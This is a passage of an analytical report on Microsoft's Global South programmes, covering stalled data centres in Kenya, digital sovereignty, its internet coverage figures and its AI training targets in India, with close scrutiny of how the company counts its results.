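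By August, *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (Africa Confidential, 2026) was describing the project as suspended. In September, Microsoft put Angela Nganga, a specialist in government relations, in charge of East Africa, and *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still described Olkaria as stalled. No later report of an agreement, a formal cancellation or the start of construction has emerged.

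Microsoft may also be closing its engineering operations in Nairobi. Whitehead (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* that staff learned of the decision on 12 October. The centre employed software engineers and did not help run a cloud region, so its closure is weak evidence about the Olkaria data centre. But Kenya could end up with neither the data centre nor the engineering jobs.

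### The case for smaller data centres

Some experts think African countries should build smaller data centres. Stanislav Kazanov, a data engineer at the software company Innowise, warns that Africa cannot simply copy the very large data centres of richer countries, according to the same article, which allAfrica republished from the Rwandan newspaper The New Times. Rwanda's power stations can produce about 406 MW, so one 100 MW AI centre would use about a quarter of that. Kazanov proposes building modular data centres from ready-made units next to geothermal or solar plants. This avoids a ten-year wait for a better grid and reduces the power lost in transmission.

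Smaller data centres also carry less financial risk. A 5 MW centre needs far fewer customers to break even than a 100 MW one, and its owner can add units as customers arrive. The owner would therefore have less reason to ask the state for a guarantee.

Africa would benefit from more computing power. In May 2026, renting an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, cost about $13.55 an hour in Africa, compared with a world average of $7.32, according to Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks such prices. Rees blames the difference on scarce supply and expensive energy, and advises African developers to concentrate on inference (running a finished model) because it can use chips that draw much less power than those for training a new one. Small data centres suit that work well, since running a model that answers farmers' questions, for example, does not require 100 MW.

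The case has limits. The companies followed half of Kazanov's advice at Olkaria by choosing the site for its power plants, but the project still stalled. Small centres cost more per unit of computing, because large ones spread the cost of staff, security and backup power over more machines. A small centre also cannot offer the full range of Azure services across three separate zones, which a bank might want. Some of the people making the case also have a commercial interest in the alternative. Snehar Shah, who argued for more self-reliant African infrastructure at the same Nairobi technology conference as Okoth, runs a data centre company.

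Smaller projects also face delays. Semafor expected Nxtra's centre in Tatu City to open in 2026, but Telecompaper's *Airtel Kenya pushes Nxtra data centre launch in Tatu City* gives a new target of July 2027. It would still be the largest data centre in East Africa. Microsoft is also discussing a separate 60 MW project with EcoCloud, a local developer. That would be closer to what Kenya's grid and market can support, but the parties would need to agree on who pays for unused capacity.

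Another option is to bypass the national grid entirely, as the Greek energy company Amaco has proposed for a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). The centre would not take power from other grid users, but it would still have the problem of finding customers.

### Mexico, South Africa, Brazil and Southeast Asia

In Mexico, Microsoft opened a cloud region in Querétaro in 2024.

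In South Africa, where Microsoft already has data centre regions, it announced a $329 million expansion in April 2026. Smith said the money would secure land, prepare power and water supplies, and add capacity to existing sites. The Next Web describes the expansion as partly a hedge against the delays in Kenya, since South Africa has more private customers and Microsoft needs a state guarantee less there.

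Microsoft's first AI data centres in Brazil, at Hortolândia and Sumaré in São Paulo state, opened with the older evaporation towers. The newspaper Folha de S.Paulo found documents indicating that they could use about as much water as 15,000 people, according to an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2026). Microsoft told residents that it would run the towers about 10 percent of the time, when the temperature passes 29.4°C. The local water company sees no risk to supply. Hyderabad is hotter than São Paulo state for much of the year, so climate alone cannot explain why the Brazilian centres have a design that uses more water than Hyderabad's. Cost or timing may be the reason, but Microsoft declined to comment.

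Microsoft opened cloud regions in Indonesia and Malaysia in May 2025, each with three availability zones, and plans another in Thailand. Water is again a concern near Jakarta, which is sinking partly because people have pumped out the groundwater beneath it. The Star reports that Microsoft cut its forecast of 2030 water use in the area from 1.9 billion litres to 664 million. The lower figure is still about 75 percent above the 380 million litres Microsoft had expected to use in 2026.

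### What Microsoft offers on sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is a country's ability to control the data, systems and suppliers on which its digital services depend. Microsoft uses the term in several ways. A Microsoft e-book for European customers defines it as the capacity of a state or organisation to operate online under its own laws and in line with its own interests. After a conference in Brussels, Microsoft (2026) called it "a continuous risk management discipline". *Microsoft promotes AI sovereignty through local data* (Chang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company presented AI sovereignty as giving priority to local languages, culture and values rather than building isolated national systems.

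These definitions cover different things. A country could have a chatbot that works very well in Swahili and a careful plan for managing risk, and still lose access to its hospital records if a foreign company cut off the service. The e-book's definition comes closest to what worries governments.

Smith and Crampton list three kinds of offering: sovereign controls in the public cloud, private sovereign systems, and work with national partners. These would work differently for, for example, a health ministry that wants to store patient records and use AI to summarise them.

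**Sovereign controls in the public cloud.** The ministry rents space in Microsoft's ordinary data centres, alongside other customers, but sets rules about where its records stay and who can open them. Microsoft sells tools for this under the name Microsoft Cloud for Sovereignty. The most important control is encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. If the ministry alone holds the key, Microsoft can hand over only scrambled records. But an AI model has to read a record to summarise it, so the system must unscramble the data while it works. Special processors can protect the data during that step, but the ministry then depends on Microsoft to set them up properly.

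In a private sovereign system, a ministry runs Microsoft software, such as Azure Local, on servers in its own building. The ministry controls physical access and the network connection, but it has to buy the servers, pay people to maintain them, and keep getting licences and security updates from Microsoft. Many poorer countries would find that expensive. *Designing for sovereign AI* (Speirs, 2026) presents the private and public options as a shared foundation, with the customer choosing what runs where.

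Microsoft can work with a national partner, a local company that runs the data centre or sells the service. In India, it operates two data centres with Jio, a telecoms company. A government can regulate a partner that is subject to its national law, but how much control this brings depends on whether the partner could keep the system running without Microsoft. At Olkaria, in Kenya, the partner was from the United Arab Emirates, so a Kenyan ministry would have relied on one American company and one Emirati company.

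Microsoft has made firmer promises in Europe. It put a board of European nationals in charge of its data centre operations there and promised to challenge government demands for the data of EU public bodies and businesses wherever it has legal grounds. It was responding to customers' fears, described in Forrester's *Microsoft Races To Reassure Anxious Tech Execs In Europe*, that political disputes with the United States could raise costs or interrupt services. Smith and Crampton make no comparable promise to the Global South in their post. Malawi has much less bargaining power than European governments, which are large customers with strong regulators.

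Smith and Crampton also point to the Trusted Tech Alliance, which Microsoft and 15 other technology companies launched at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. The members come from 11 countries on four continents and have agreed to five principles "designed to ensure trust in technology". Smith and Crampton do not list the principles or say who checks that members keep to them. The principles are promises by companies, so they cannot release a member from the laws of its home country.

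### The dependence objection

Critics of foreign cloud companies can grant all of this and still object that the country remains dependent. Their argument goes like this:

1. Microsoft is a US company, so it must obey US law wherever its data centres are.
2. Once a government has built its services on Microsoft's cloud, it is costly to leave.
3. A country that cannot shield its supplier from a foreign government, and cannot easily change supplier, depends on both of them.
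4. A Microsoft data centre on national soil therefore leaves the country dependent.

The claim about US law is correct. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid legal order can require a US company to produce data it controls, even if the data is on a server abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to US authorities without France's permission, though he said this had not happened. Chang reports a similar warning from Stanford about US jurisdiction. Encryption with a key that only the customer holds helps protect stored records from US authorities, but it offers much less protection for data an AI service has to read.

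Governments can also make a company stop serving a customer, and encryption does not prevent this. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored them about a week later, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. Although the sanctions were European, not American, the case shows that a company in India can lose its email because of a decision made elsewhere. A private system that runs without a connection to Microsoft would keep working longer, at least until it needed an update.

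The cost of leaving Azure is harder to estimate. A ministry that wants to move has to copy its data, rewrite software that uses features found only in Azure, and retrain its staff. CX Today's *Microsoft Steps Up Efforts to Support European Customers’ Data Sovereignty* reports that public administrators in Europe complain about having to buy bundles of products when they want only some of the parts. These complaints are evidence of high prices and limited choice, but they don't measure the cost of switching.

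Some products are also harder to replace than others. A ministry can often replace the AI model behind a chatbot fairly easily, particularly now that anyone can download and run good models. Replacing the databases and login systems around it is much harder. The premise is therefore stronger for the cloud as a whole than for AI, and stronger for a government that has used Microsoft's products for twenty years than for one just starting out.

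If both premises hold, the country is dependent to some degree, but that dependence should be compared with the alternatives. A government that turns Microsoft away may buy from Huawei, which is expanding in Kenya, and come under Beijing's influence instead of Washington's. If it builds its own data centre, it will probably use American-designed chips. Only a country with an unusually complete technology industry could avoid foreign suppliers altogether.

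"AI sovereignty doesn't mean doing it alone," Natasha Crampton told Euronews in July 2026 (*‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief*, Euronews, 2026). She was speaking on the sidelines of the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva, according to *Microsoft’s AI Sovereignty Model Could Shape the Future of Government AI* (Allen, 2026).

This is a sound answer to people who want every country to build everything itself. Countries import medicines, aircraft and fuel without ceasing to be sovereign. Waiting for a national alternative would also delay the benefits of AI, if it is as useful as Microsoft believes. At a company sovereignty summit in Cape Town in June, Microsoft vice president Didier Ongena compared AI to the printing press (Carew, 2026, *Rethinking digital sovereignty in the AI era*).

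But the reply doesn't address the premises about US law and switching costs. It disputes only the assumption that any reliance on foreigners is a loss of sovereignty, which often accompanies the objection's conclusion but isn't needed to support it. A country can work with others and remain sovereign as long as it can change who it works with. A country that buys fuel from five suppliers can replace one that lets it down, but a ministry with all its records and software on one cloud may not be able to switch.

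Governments have little influence over US law, but they can make it easier to leave a provider. They can ask for short contracts, data in standard formats and help with moving to a competitor, and they can keep essential records on a second system. The guarantee that Microsoft and G42 wanted at Olkaria would have made leaving harder. Kenya would have had to pay them for computing capacity every year, even if it had found a cheaper supplier or no longer trusted them.

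## Extending internet access

The infrastructure part of Microsoft's programme also includes internet access. Microsoft supports local firms that put up masts, lay fibre and sell connections, mostly in rural areas, and builds almost nothing itself. It adds up the number of people those firms report reaching.

### The goal and the result

Microsoft began this work in the rural United States in 2017 as Airband and took it abroad two years later. In December 2022 it set a goal of bringing internet access to 250 million people by the end of 2025, including 100 million in Africa. According to Microsoft's *Expanding our commitments in Africa* (2022), the company had already helped 51 million people get access by then, 9 million of them in Africa. Later totals appear to include these 51 million, which would leave about 200 million to reach in three years.

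Microsoft announced the result in *Celebrating 250 million* on 24 February 2026, a week after the New Delhi post. It reported "connectivity coverage" for over 299 million people worldwide, including more than 124 million in Africa. By its own count, the company beat its overall target by about 20 percent and its African target by 24 percent.

Most of the increase came in the 14 months before the deadline. In October 2024, Microsoft's *Bridging the digital divide* gave totals of 7.4 million people in the United States and nearly 100 million elsewhere, which meant Microsoft had added about 56 million people in 22 months. It then added roughly 190 million by the deadline, about five times as many per month. Microsoft has not explained the jump. Several partners had plans that ran to the end of 2025, so large networks may have opened near the deadline. Partners may also have reported late, or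 Microsoft may have started counting more generously.

### What it takes to count as reached

A network's reach can be measured by coverage, subscriptions or regular use. Suppose a company builds a mast whose signal can reach 5,000 people. All 5,000 have coverage. If 200 households and a school sign up, the company has 201 subscriptions. If 900 people go online through those connections in a typical week, the network has 900 regular users.

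Microsoft has not been consistent about whether it means internet access or coverage. It set its goal in terms of "internet access", and Microsoft (2025) said that it had "provided internet access to over 117 million people in Africa", but it later reported the result as coverage. Headlines tend to use the stronger claim of access, as in Digital Watch's *Over 299 million people gain internet access through global connectivity*.

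In Developing Telecoms' *Microsoft on connecting 117 million Africans and what comes next*, Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, defined a connected individual as someone who now has reliable access to the internet, by fibre, wireless or another technology. She said Microsoft gets the numbers from its partners' reports. Her definition could still mean either coverage or use, but the figures for one partner, the Kenyan internet provider Mawingu, show which it is.

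| What the figure counts | Mawingu's figure | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| People "reached" | 28 million | Nakagawa |
| People "impacted" | about 250,000 | Mawingu |
| Subscribers | 84,099 | Mwanaspoti |
| Homes and businesses connected | over 35,000 | Mawingu |

Mwanaspoti's *Elon Musk’s Starlink expands in Kenya with Mawingu partnership* gives the subscriber figure, and a press release by Mawingu Networks (2026) gives the company's own figures. The two customer counts don't match, perhaps because one includes accounts at public hotspots, but both are far below 28 million. If five people shared each of the 84,099 subscriptions, Mawingu would serve about 420,000 people, or 1.5 percent of the 28 million Microsoft credits it with. Mawingu hopes to have "impacted" one million Africans by 2028. The 28 million must therefore be people who live where its network could serve them.

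Microsoft has itself criticised this kind of counting. In a dispute with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, it complained that the FCC counted a whole census block as served if one customer there had broadband, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Rips FCC For Misleading And Inaccurate US Broadband Coverage Maps*. The FCC said that 24.7 million Americans lacked broadband coverage, while Microsoft's data showed that 162.8 million were not using the internet at broadband speeds, as Silicon UK's *Microsoft Disputes FCC Broadband Coverage Figures* reports. Microsoft wanted the FCC to look at actual use as well as availability, and it should do the same in its own count in Africa.

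Coverage still matters because people can't subscribe to a network that doesn't reach them. But 299 million is an upper limit on how many people these networks have brought online, and the real number is probably a small fraction of that.

Microsoft's total may also count some people twice. Mawingu and Cassava Technologies, Microsoft's other large African partner, both operate in Kenya, and Microsoft does not say whether it adjusts for people whom both could serve. It also does not say how much help a partner must receive before everyone in the partner's coverage area is counted. A company with its own investors might have built much of its network without Microsoft's help.

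### Which countries count

In their post of 17 February, Smith and Crampton say the 250 million people are in the Global South. Microsoft's 2022 goal covered people "around the world", and the result also includes people outside the Global South. Airband's earlier target, 40 million people by July 2022, explicitly included the United States. Microsoft's *Sustainable and Connected Communities*, the programme's current web page, lists broadband projects in Wisconsin, Nebraska and Texas alongside those in Kenya and India.

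Smith and Crampton's wording is loose, but the goal was very likely met on either reading. Subtracting the 7.4 million Americans leaves about 292 million people, and the American total would have had to grow more than sixfold in little over a year to bring the rest below 250 million.

About 175 million of the 299 million people live outside Africa, but it is much harder to tell where, because Microsoft publishes no breakdown by country. TechAfrica News' *Microsoft Airband Connects 40 Million People Across Africa and Latin America* (2023) reproduces Microsoft's plans to extend access to 11 million people in Brazil, 3 million each in Colombia and Guatemala, and 1 million in Chile. A satellite deal with Viasat was to add 5 million people outside Africa, and a partner in India was to add half a million. Even if every plan succeeded, these people and the Americans would total a little over 30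 million.

More than 140 million people therefore belong to projects that Microsoft has publicised less, or to expansions of these ones. This isn't evidence of a mistake, since Microsoft has other partners, but it means that an official in Indonesia or Peru, for example, cannot find out how many of the 299 million live there or check the figure against the country's own survey of internet use.

### How the partnerships work

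Microsoft gives its partners technical advice, seed money and a business model that has worked elsewhere. The partners then build and own the networks and charge the customers. The February announcement names five partners. Some of the figures below are old, and they do not all measure the same thing.

| Partner | Where it works with Microsoft | What it provides | Reported or planned reach |
|---|---|---|---|
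| Cassava Technologies | South Africa, Malawi, Kenya, Zambia | High-speed internet | 30 million |
| Mawingu | Kenya, Tanzania; Uganda in the 2023 plan | Rural wireless and fibre | 28 million |
| Tizeti | Nigeria, Ghana; Côte d'Ivoire in the 2023 plan | Solar-powered Wi-Fi | 900,000 in Nigeria by 2023; almost 5 million planned in Côte d'Ivoire |
| Anditel | Colombia | Internet and solar power | Nearly 1.2 million by 2023; 3 million more planned |
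| AirJaldi | India (12 states) | Rural wireless and fibre | 240,000 users and beneficiaries around 2021; 500,000 planned |

Cassava and Mawingu account for about half of the 117 million Africans in Microsoft's November 2025 count. Cassava's subsidiary Liquid Intelligent Technologies had promised to reach 20 million people by the end of 2025, starting with the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia, and Cassava exceeded that target by half. Of those three countries, Microsoft names only Zambia in its description of the result. The other two are poor and have very large rural populations, so it would be useful to know whether Cassava reached fewer people there than planned.

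AirJaldi, for example, is a small provider that buys bandwidth in bulk from India's big telecoms companies, connects to their networks, and relays the signal wirelessly to villages those companies have not found worth serving. The power fails daily in many of these villages, so AirJaldi's relays run on solar panels and batteries. According to Microsoft's *Fast and reliable internet connectivity brings new hope to rural villages*, Microsoft gave AirJaldi a grant in 2016, invested in it in 2018 to fund its expansion, and helped it choose equipment and plan sites. AirJaldi found it difficult and expensive to bring technicians in from the cities, so it trains local people instead.

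Mawingu was funded in a similar way. Microsoft paid for a pilot around the town of Nanyuki, and in 2016 a US government development lender provided a $4.1 million loan for expansion into central Kenya, according to Microsoft's *How a decade of innovation and collaboration helped bridge East Africa’s connectivity*. In theory, Microsoft's grant made the loan easier to get by paying for a risky trial that a lender would refuse to fund.

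This model relies heavily on public money. Microsoft's partners in the United States have won more than $725 million in government awards for infrastructure, and Microsoft has said the progress there would have been impossible without Congress. It hoped to repeat this abroad and praised the US aid agency USAID for its leadership, but the US government closed the agency in 2025. African governments have far less to spend, which may be why Nakagawa now looks for partners who can combine public and private capital, such as the African Development Bank.

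Microsoft also gains customers. Mawingu and AirJaldi both run their operations on Azure, and Microsoft calls AirJaldi the world's first internet provider to run entirely on it. The income from these two small companies is trivial for Microsoft, but the people they bring online may go on to use its products, which could bring a larger return.

Anditel's work in Colombia also includes electricity. Inírida, a town in the Amazon region, is not on the national grid and has relied on diesel generators that often ran for only a few hours a day. A 2.49-megawatt solar plant now supplies 18 percent of the town's electricity, and a second phase with batteries should raise that to about a third. Households cannot get online when their routers have no power, so in a place like Inírida the solar panels may increase internet use as much as the network does.

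### The Starlink hubs in Kenya

In February, Microsoft also announced a partnership with Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service. The partnership begins with 450 community hubs in Kenya, including schools, farmer cooperatives and aggregation centres, where farmers pool their crops for sale.

Starlink connects each hub to the internet. Mawingu installs the equipment, connects it to its own network and maintains the sites. Mwanaspoti reports that Microsoft will pay for the hubs, but Microsoft says only that it is "supporting" them. The companies' announcements don't specify the cost, how long Microsoft's support will last or whether visitors will be charged.

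Starlink's main problem in rural Kenya is the upfront price of the dish. Few smallholders could afford one, but a cooperative with several hundred members can share a single dish. Starlink had 0.8 percent of Kenya's fixed internet market at the time, so shared connections also help it reach new customers.

Farmers should get market prices, contact with new buyers, training and AI tools at a place they already visit. Nakagawa described a Kenyan rice cooperative that used to keep its records on paper. Its farmers can now upload data as they go, track their yields and apply for financial services. In a related scheme with Mastercard, Microsoft is supporting a programme in which trainers teach digital skills to 50,000 Kenyan farmers, and it is training another 10,000 directly.

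The rice cooperative is one success that Microsoft picked out, and the hubs were still mostly a plan in March 2026, when Microsoft's *Building sustainable and connected communities worldwide* said that Mawingu "will lead" the installation. The scale is also modest. If each of the 450 hubs attracted 1,000 regular users, a lot for a village cooperative, they would serve 450,000 people, less than 2 percent of the 28 million in Mawingu's coverage figure. But those people would actually be online, and there would be more of them than Mawingu says it has "impacted" so far.

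Whether the hubs last will depend on who pays the monthly bill once Microsoft stops. A shop in Churni, a village in the Indian state of Maharashtra, suggests that a shared connection can pay for itself. Its owner, Aakash Alokar, helps people do government paperwork and banking online. He nearly closed the shop because the mobile signal was so poor that customers travelled 65 kilometres to another town instead. After AirJaldi brought broadband to the area, business grew and he hired two people. But Alokar charges for services that people need several times a year, and a school or a farmers' cooperative may have nothing similar to sell.

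### Does lack of access hold AI use back?

Extending internet access increases AI use only if newly connected people choose to use AI. Microsoft's main evidence that they would comes from Misra and colleagues, who find that 23 percent of people online in the 15 least connected economies use AI, compared with 20 percent of people online elsewhere. They calculate these rates by dividing the AI User Share, Microsoft's estimate of the proportion of working-age people who use AI, by the proportion of the population that is online. This raises Zambia's figure from 12 percent to 34 percent and Pakistan's from 10 percent to 33 percent.

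Before that division, only 9 percent of working-age people in the 15 economies use AI, versus 17 percent across all 111 economies in the comparison. On these figures, people in the 15 economies who have an internet connection are not behind, which suggests that the gap is not due to a lack of interest in AI.

The low-access countries' lead, 23 percent to 20, depends on how the average is calculated. Weighting each economy by its population reproduces the published figures almost exactly, so Misra and colleagues probably did this. Pakistan then dominates the result, because it has about a third of the people in the low-access group and one of the highest scores. Without Pakistan, the group's average falls to about 18 percent. If every economy counts equally, the paper's country table gives about 21 percent for the 15 low-access economies and 23 percent for the rest, so the two groups are roughly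 level.

The division also overstates AI use among internet users in countries with many children, because AI use is measured as a share of people aged 15 to 64, while internet use is measured as a share of everyone, including infants. About a third of Zambians are online, and only a little over half are of working age. If every Zambian online were of working age, about 60 percent of that age group would be online, and AI use among internet users would be about 19 percent instead of 34. The true figure lies between the two. In Germany, where nearly everyone is online, the same correction would change very little, so the error favours the countries whose enthusiasm Misra and colleagues want to demonstrate.

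Some of the most striking values are based on regional averages. AI use among people online is listed as 55 percent in Burundi and 66 percent in Uganda, higher than in France or Norway. Microsoft had too little data on either country, so Misra and colleagues took the average for an East African group, 6.4 percent, and divided it by each country's internet use. Tanzania is in the same group, but its value is only 23 percent because more Tanzanians are online. The differences between the three countries therefore reflect only their internet figures, not their interest in AI. Misra and colleagues mark these values as regional estimates and leave them out of the 15-economy average, but readers of the table could easily mistake Burundi for a world leader in AI use.

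People already online tend to be richer and better educated than those who are not, so newcomers may use AI less, as Misra and colleagues partly concede. If another third of Zambians came online and used AI at half the rate of current internet users, national AI use would rise from 12 to about 17 percent. If they used it at the same rate, it would reach 23 percent.

As a check, Misra and colleagues compared their results with Google searches for "ChatGPT", which were unusually common in Pakistan, Nepal and Sri Lanka, among other countries. Only people online can search Google, so the check has the same bias toward internet users. Sri Lanka also fits the comparison poorly, because they estimate that only 12 percent of its internet users use AI, one of the lower rates in the table.

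Even allowing for these objections, people online in poor countries seem to use AI at close to the same rate as people online elsewhere, despite much lower incomes and, often, tools that work badly in their languages. Lack of interest is therefore unlikely to be their main obstacle. For people without a connection, the evidence is indirect. The best test would be to see whether AI use rises in districts where a partner such as Mawingu has recently begun providing internet access. Microsoft has the coverage reports and usage data to attempt this.

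Even if access is the obstacle, more coverage may not remove it. Misra and colleagues measure access by whether people are online, while Microsoft's figure of 299 million includes everyone who could be. Most of the world's offline population already lives within range of a mobile internet signal. They lack a smartphone, money for data, the skills to use the internet or a reason to go online, and extending coverage does little about any of these unless it lowers prices.

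Microsoft has begun to say much the same. In February it promised to focus on adoption as well as coverage, but it set no new target. When Developing Telecoms asked Nakagawa how many more people the company could connect in three years, she said it was hard to put a number on it. One partner, the Kenyan company M-KOPA, already addresses the cost of devices by selling smartphones on credit. It has more than 7 million customers in five African countries and has worked with Microsoft for nearly a decade. A family that has coverage but has never owned a smartphone would probably benefit more from a phone they can pay for in instalments than from a second network.

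## Technology and skills for schools and nonprofits

People get little from a phone and an internet connection if they don't know how to use them, and by Microsoft's count fewer than half the people in the Global South have basic digital skills. Microsoft is responding by giving schools and nonprofits free or cheap software and training very large numbers of people, mostly through short online courses.

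### What Microsoft Elevate provides

Microsoft runs most of this work through Microsoft Elevate, launched in July 2025. Microsoft (2025) describes Elevate as one organisation for its "technology support, donations, and sales" to schools, community colleges and nonprofits. It replaced Microsoft Philanthropies, the company's charitable arm, and Tech for Social Impact, a team that served nonprofits and put part of its profit back into programmes for them. Elevate keeps that arrangement, so it is partly a charity and partly a sales department. The Spokesman-Review's *A week after layoffs linked to AI cost, Microsoft pledges $4B* reports that Elevate started with about 300 employees. That is very few for training millions of people, so most of the teaching has to happen online or through partners.

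Through Elevate, Microsoft offers schools cloud services, AI tools and teacher training. Nonprofits get similar products, and in March 2026 Microsoft added Elevate for Changemakers, which offers their leaders AI credentials, a peer network and training materials for particular jobs.

Microsoft promised to donate more than $4 billion in cash and technology worldwide over five years, an average of $800 million a year. *Empowering the nonprofit sector to meet tomorrow's challenges* (2026) puts the company's help for the next year alone at more than $5 billion, including discounts. If donations stay near their average, discounts must make up most of that help. They probably make up most of it in the Global South too, because even if every donated dollar went there, donations would cover less than half of the $2 billion a year that Microsoft reports spending there on these programmes.

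### What a credential requires

Microsoft's training targets use similar verbs for different achievements. For example, Microsoft has reached a lecturer at a technical college in Pune once its course appears on the website her college uses, and it has trained her when she finishes the course. She holds a credential when she passes whatever test follows and downloads the certificate. She may still be unable to do anything new, such as use AI to write exam questions and spot the ones with wrong answers. Her students would benefit mainly from that ability, but it is the hardest of the four outcomes to count.

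Elevate's credentials range "from foundational fluency to advanced technical training", and the shortest take less than an hour. Microsoft's *AI learning resources* lists a four-to-five-hour course for teachers and a Minecraft-based introduction that takes less than an hour under the heading "Earn an AI Credential". Nonprofit workers can take a one-to-two-hour introduction, and policymakers can learn about "leading responsible AI" in under an hour. Microsoft doesn't say which of these count towards its targets.

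One of the longer courses is Career Essentials in Generative AI, which Microsoft made with LinkedIn, the professional network it owns. Learners log into LinkedIn Learning and watch about six hours of video on the main AI models, content creation, ethics and tools such as Microsoft's assistant Copilot. After passing a final exam, they can download a certificate and add it to their LinkedIn profile, according to Chicago Public Library's *Career Essentials in Generative AI by Microsoft and LinkedIn*. Crouse (2024), in *Microsoft's First Generative AI Certificate Is Available for Free*, puts the length at five hours and describes five modules, some with quizzes or a workbook.

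At the end of 2024, the course was available in English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German, Chinese and Japanese. Many educated people in the Global South read one of these languages, but a village teacher who works in Hindi or Hausa may not read any of them well enough to follow the course. Microsoft may have added languages since then.

Microsoft also offers Applied Skills credentials, which require people to demonstrate that they can use its products in realistic situations. The company's totals would be much more informative if it reported these credentials separately from certificates for short courses.

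Teachers have their own programme, with three levels called Explorer, Expert and Fellow. Explorers get a digital badge, a newsletter and access to webinars. Experts can also get vouchers for Microsoft certifications, and Microsoft invites a smaller group to become Fellows. To qualify as an Expert, a teacher completes two sets of online modules. One of them, Microsoft's *Introduction to AI literacy*, covers how to decide which tasks are unsuitable for AI and how to talk about AI in class without describing it as a person.

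Microsoft planned a further credential for mid-2026 with ISTE+ASCD, an American education association. ISTE+ASCD's *Learn more about AI literacy and the AILit Framework!* lists three courses for teachers, which total about 15 hours and are free because of the association's partnership with Microsoft. Together they take at least three times as long as the four-to-five-hour course.

### The targets

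According to Smith and Crampton, Microsoft trained 5.6 million people in India in 2025 and aims to equip 20 million people there with essential AI skills by 2030. They also give a target of 20 million people "in and beyond the Global South" with AI credentials by 2028. Microsoft has set targets for particular groups and countries too. In April, for instance, it pledged to help three million Australians build AI skills (Microsoft, 2026).

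| Number | Where | What Microsoft counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | Worldwide | People who earn an AI credential | By 2028 |
| 5.6 million | India | People trained | Done in 2025 |
| 20 million | India | People with "essential AI skills" | By 2030 |
| 2 million | India | Teachers trained | By 2030 |
| 3 million | Australia | People with "workforce ready AI skills" | By the end of 2028 |

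Only the worldwide target requires a credential, and none of the five requires proof that people can do something they could not do before.

Microsoft has moved the deadline for its worldwide target. In July 2025 it promised the 20 million credentials "in the next two years", or by mid-2027. It used the same phrase six months later, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Offers AI Community for Educators with 'Elevate' Program* (2026), but in February 2026 Smith and Crampton wrote "by 2028". This extends the original deadline by at least six months, or by about 18 if Microsoft means the end of 2028.

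Microsoft could meet its target of training 20 million people in India by training fewer people each year than the 5.6 million it reported for 2025. If those 5.6 million count towards the target, it has to train another 14.4 million over the next five years, or about 2.9 million a year. If they don't count, it has to train 4 million a year. The target is harder than these figures suggest only if "essential AI skills" means more than finishing a short course.

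Microsoft has not set a minimum share of the 20 million worldwide credentials for poorer countries. If credentials earned by Australians count, the Australian pledge, which covers three million people, could alone supply up to 15 percent of the total. That pledge is also far larger relative to population, since three million people are about 11 percent of Australia's population, while 20 million are 1.4 percent of India's.

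The same person can count towards several of these targets. Microsoft says that the two million teachers are part of its 20 million Indians. If a teacher in Delhi also earns a credential before the 2028 deadline, Microsoft's wording would allow the company to count her in the worldwide 20 million too, so she would appear in three totals after one course of four or five hours. The worldwide, Indian and teacher targets add up to 42 million people, but in the extreme case where every credential went to an Indian, the same 20 million people could satisfy all three.

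Microsoft's count of trained teachers may overlap with other companies' counts. In June 2026 the state of Maharashtra signed a letter of intent with Google to train more than 400,000 teachers in AI and digital skills over 18 months, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Signs Pact With Google To Train Over 4 Lakh Teachers* (2026). A teacher there who takes both Microsoft's and Google's courses would appear in both companies' results. Adding the results together would give a fair count of courses taken, but a government that used the total as a count of teachers would overestimate how many had received any training.

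### Elevate for Educators in India

Microsoft's largest project for schools is Elevate for Educators in India, which Brad Smith launched at a government school in Delhi on 20 February 2026. Microsoft wants to train two million teachers across more than 200,000 schools, vocational institutes and colleges by 2030, which it says will extend AI opportunities to eight million students. It also plans to equip 25,000 of these institutions with what Smith and Crampton call "inclusive AI infrastructure".

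Microsoft (2026) names five national bodies as partners, along with state education and training departments:

- the Central Board of Secondary Education, which sets school-leaving exams for schools across the country
- the National Council of Educational Research and Training, which writes model textbooks and curricula
- the All India Council for Technical Education, which regulates engineering and other technical colleges
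- the National Council for Vocational Education and Training, which regulates vocational courses
- the Directorate General of Training, which oversees the national system of industrial training institutes.

These partners matter more than the software because teachers have more reason to take a foreign company's free course if their exam board or ministry recognises it. Teachers also need the training because India is adding AI and computational thinking to the school curriculum from Grade 3 (about age eight), starting in the 2026 academic year. Microsoft plans to align the programme with DIKSHA, the government's online platform for schools, and the Skill India Digital Hub, its counterpart for job training.

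The plan for the 25,000 institutions has four components: AI Ambassadors, Educator Academies, AI Productivity Labs and Centres of Excellence. Microsoft says they will provide hands-on training and prepare institutions before AI tools enter the classroom, but it does not define them individually. Going by the names and how such schemes usually work, an ambassador is a teacher who helps colleagues, an academy runs courses for staff, a lab is a room or session for practising with AI tools, and a centre of excellence is a well-equipped institution that others can copy. It is also unclear whether the "infrastructure" includes computers. A computer lab in each of 25,000 schools would be a major investment and would cost far more than an ambassador in each.

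#### Ten teachers and four students

Training two million teachers across 200,000 institutions means an average of ten at each. India has nearly 10 million educators and roughly 1.5 million schools, or about seven teachers per school. Ten teachers would be the entire staff of many schools, but only a small part of a large college's. Microsoft seems to want to train most of the teachers at the institutions it selects, which makes sense if colleagues are supposed to help one another.

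The eight million students cannot be everyone the two million trained teachers teach, because that would be only four students per teacher. By Microsoft's own figures, India has over 200 million students, or about 20 for every educator, so two million teachers would normally teach about 40 million.

Microsoft may be counting only students who take an AI course or use an AI tool themselves. It may instead be counting the students at the 25,000 institutions it plans to equip, an average of 320 each, which is a plausible size for a school or small college. Either count would be more cautious than claiming all 40 million. But without a definition, nobody can check whether Microsoft has reached the eight million, or tell whether that figure includes students whose only connection to the programme is a trained teacher.

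#### Progress since February

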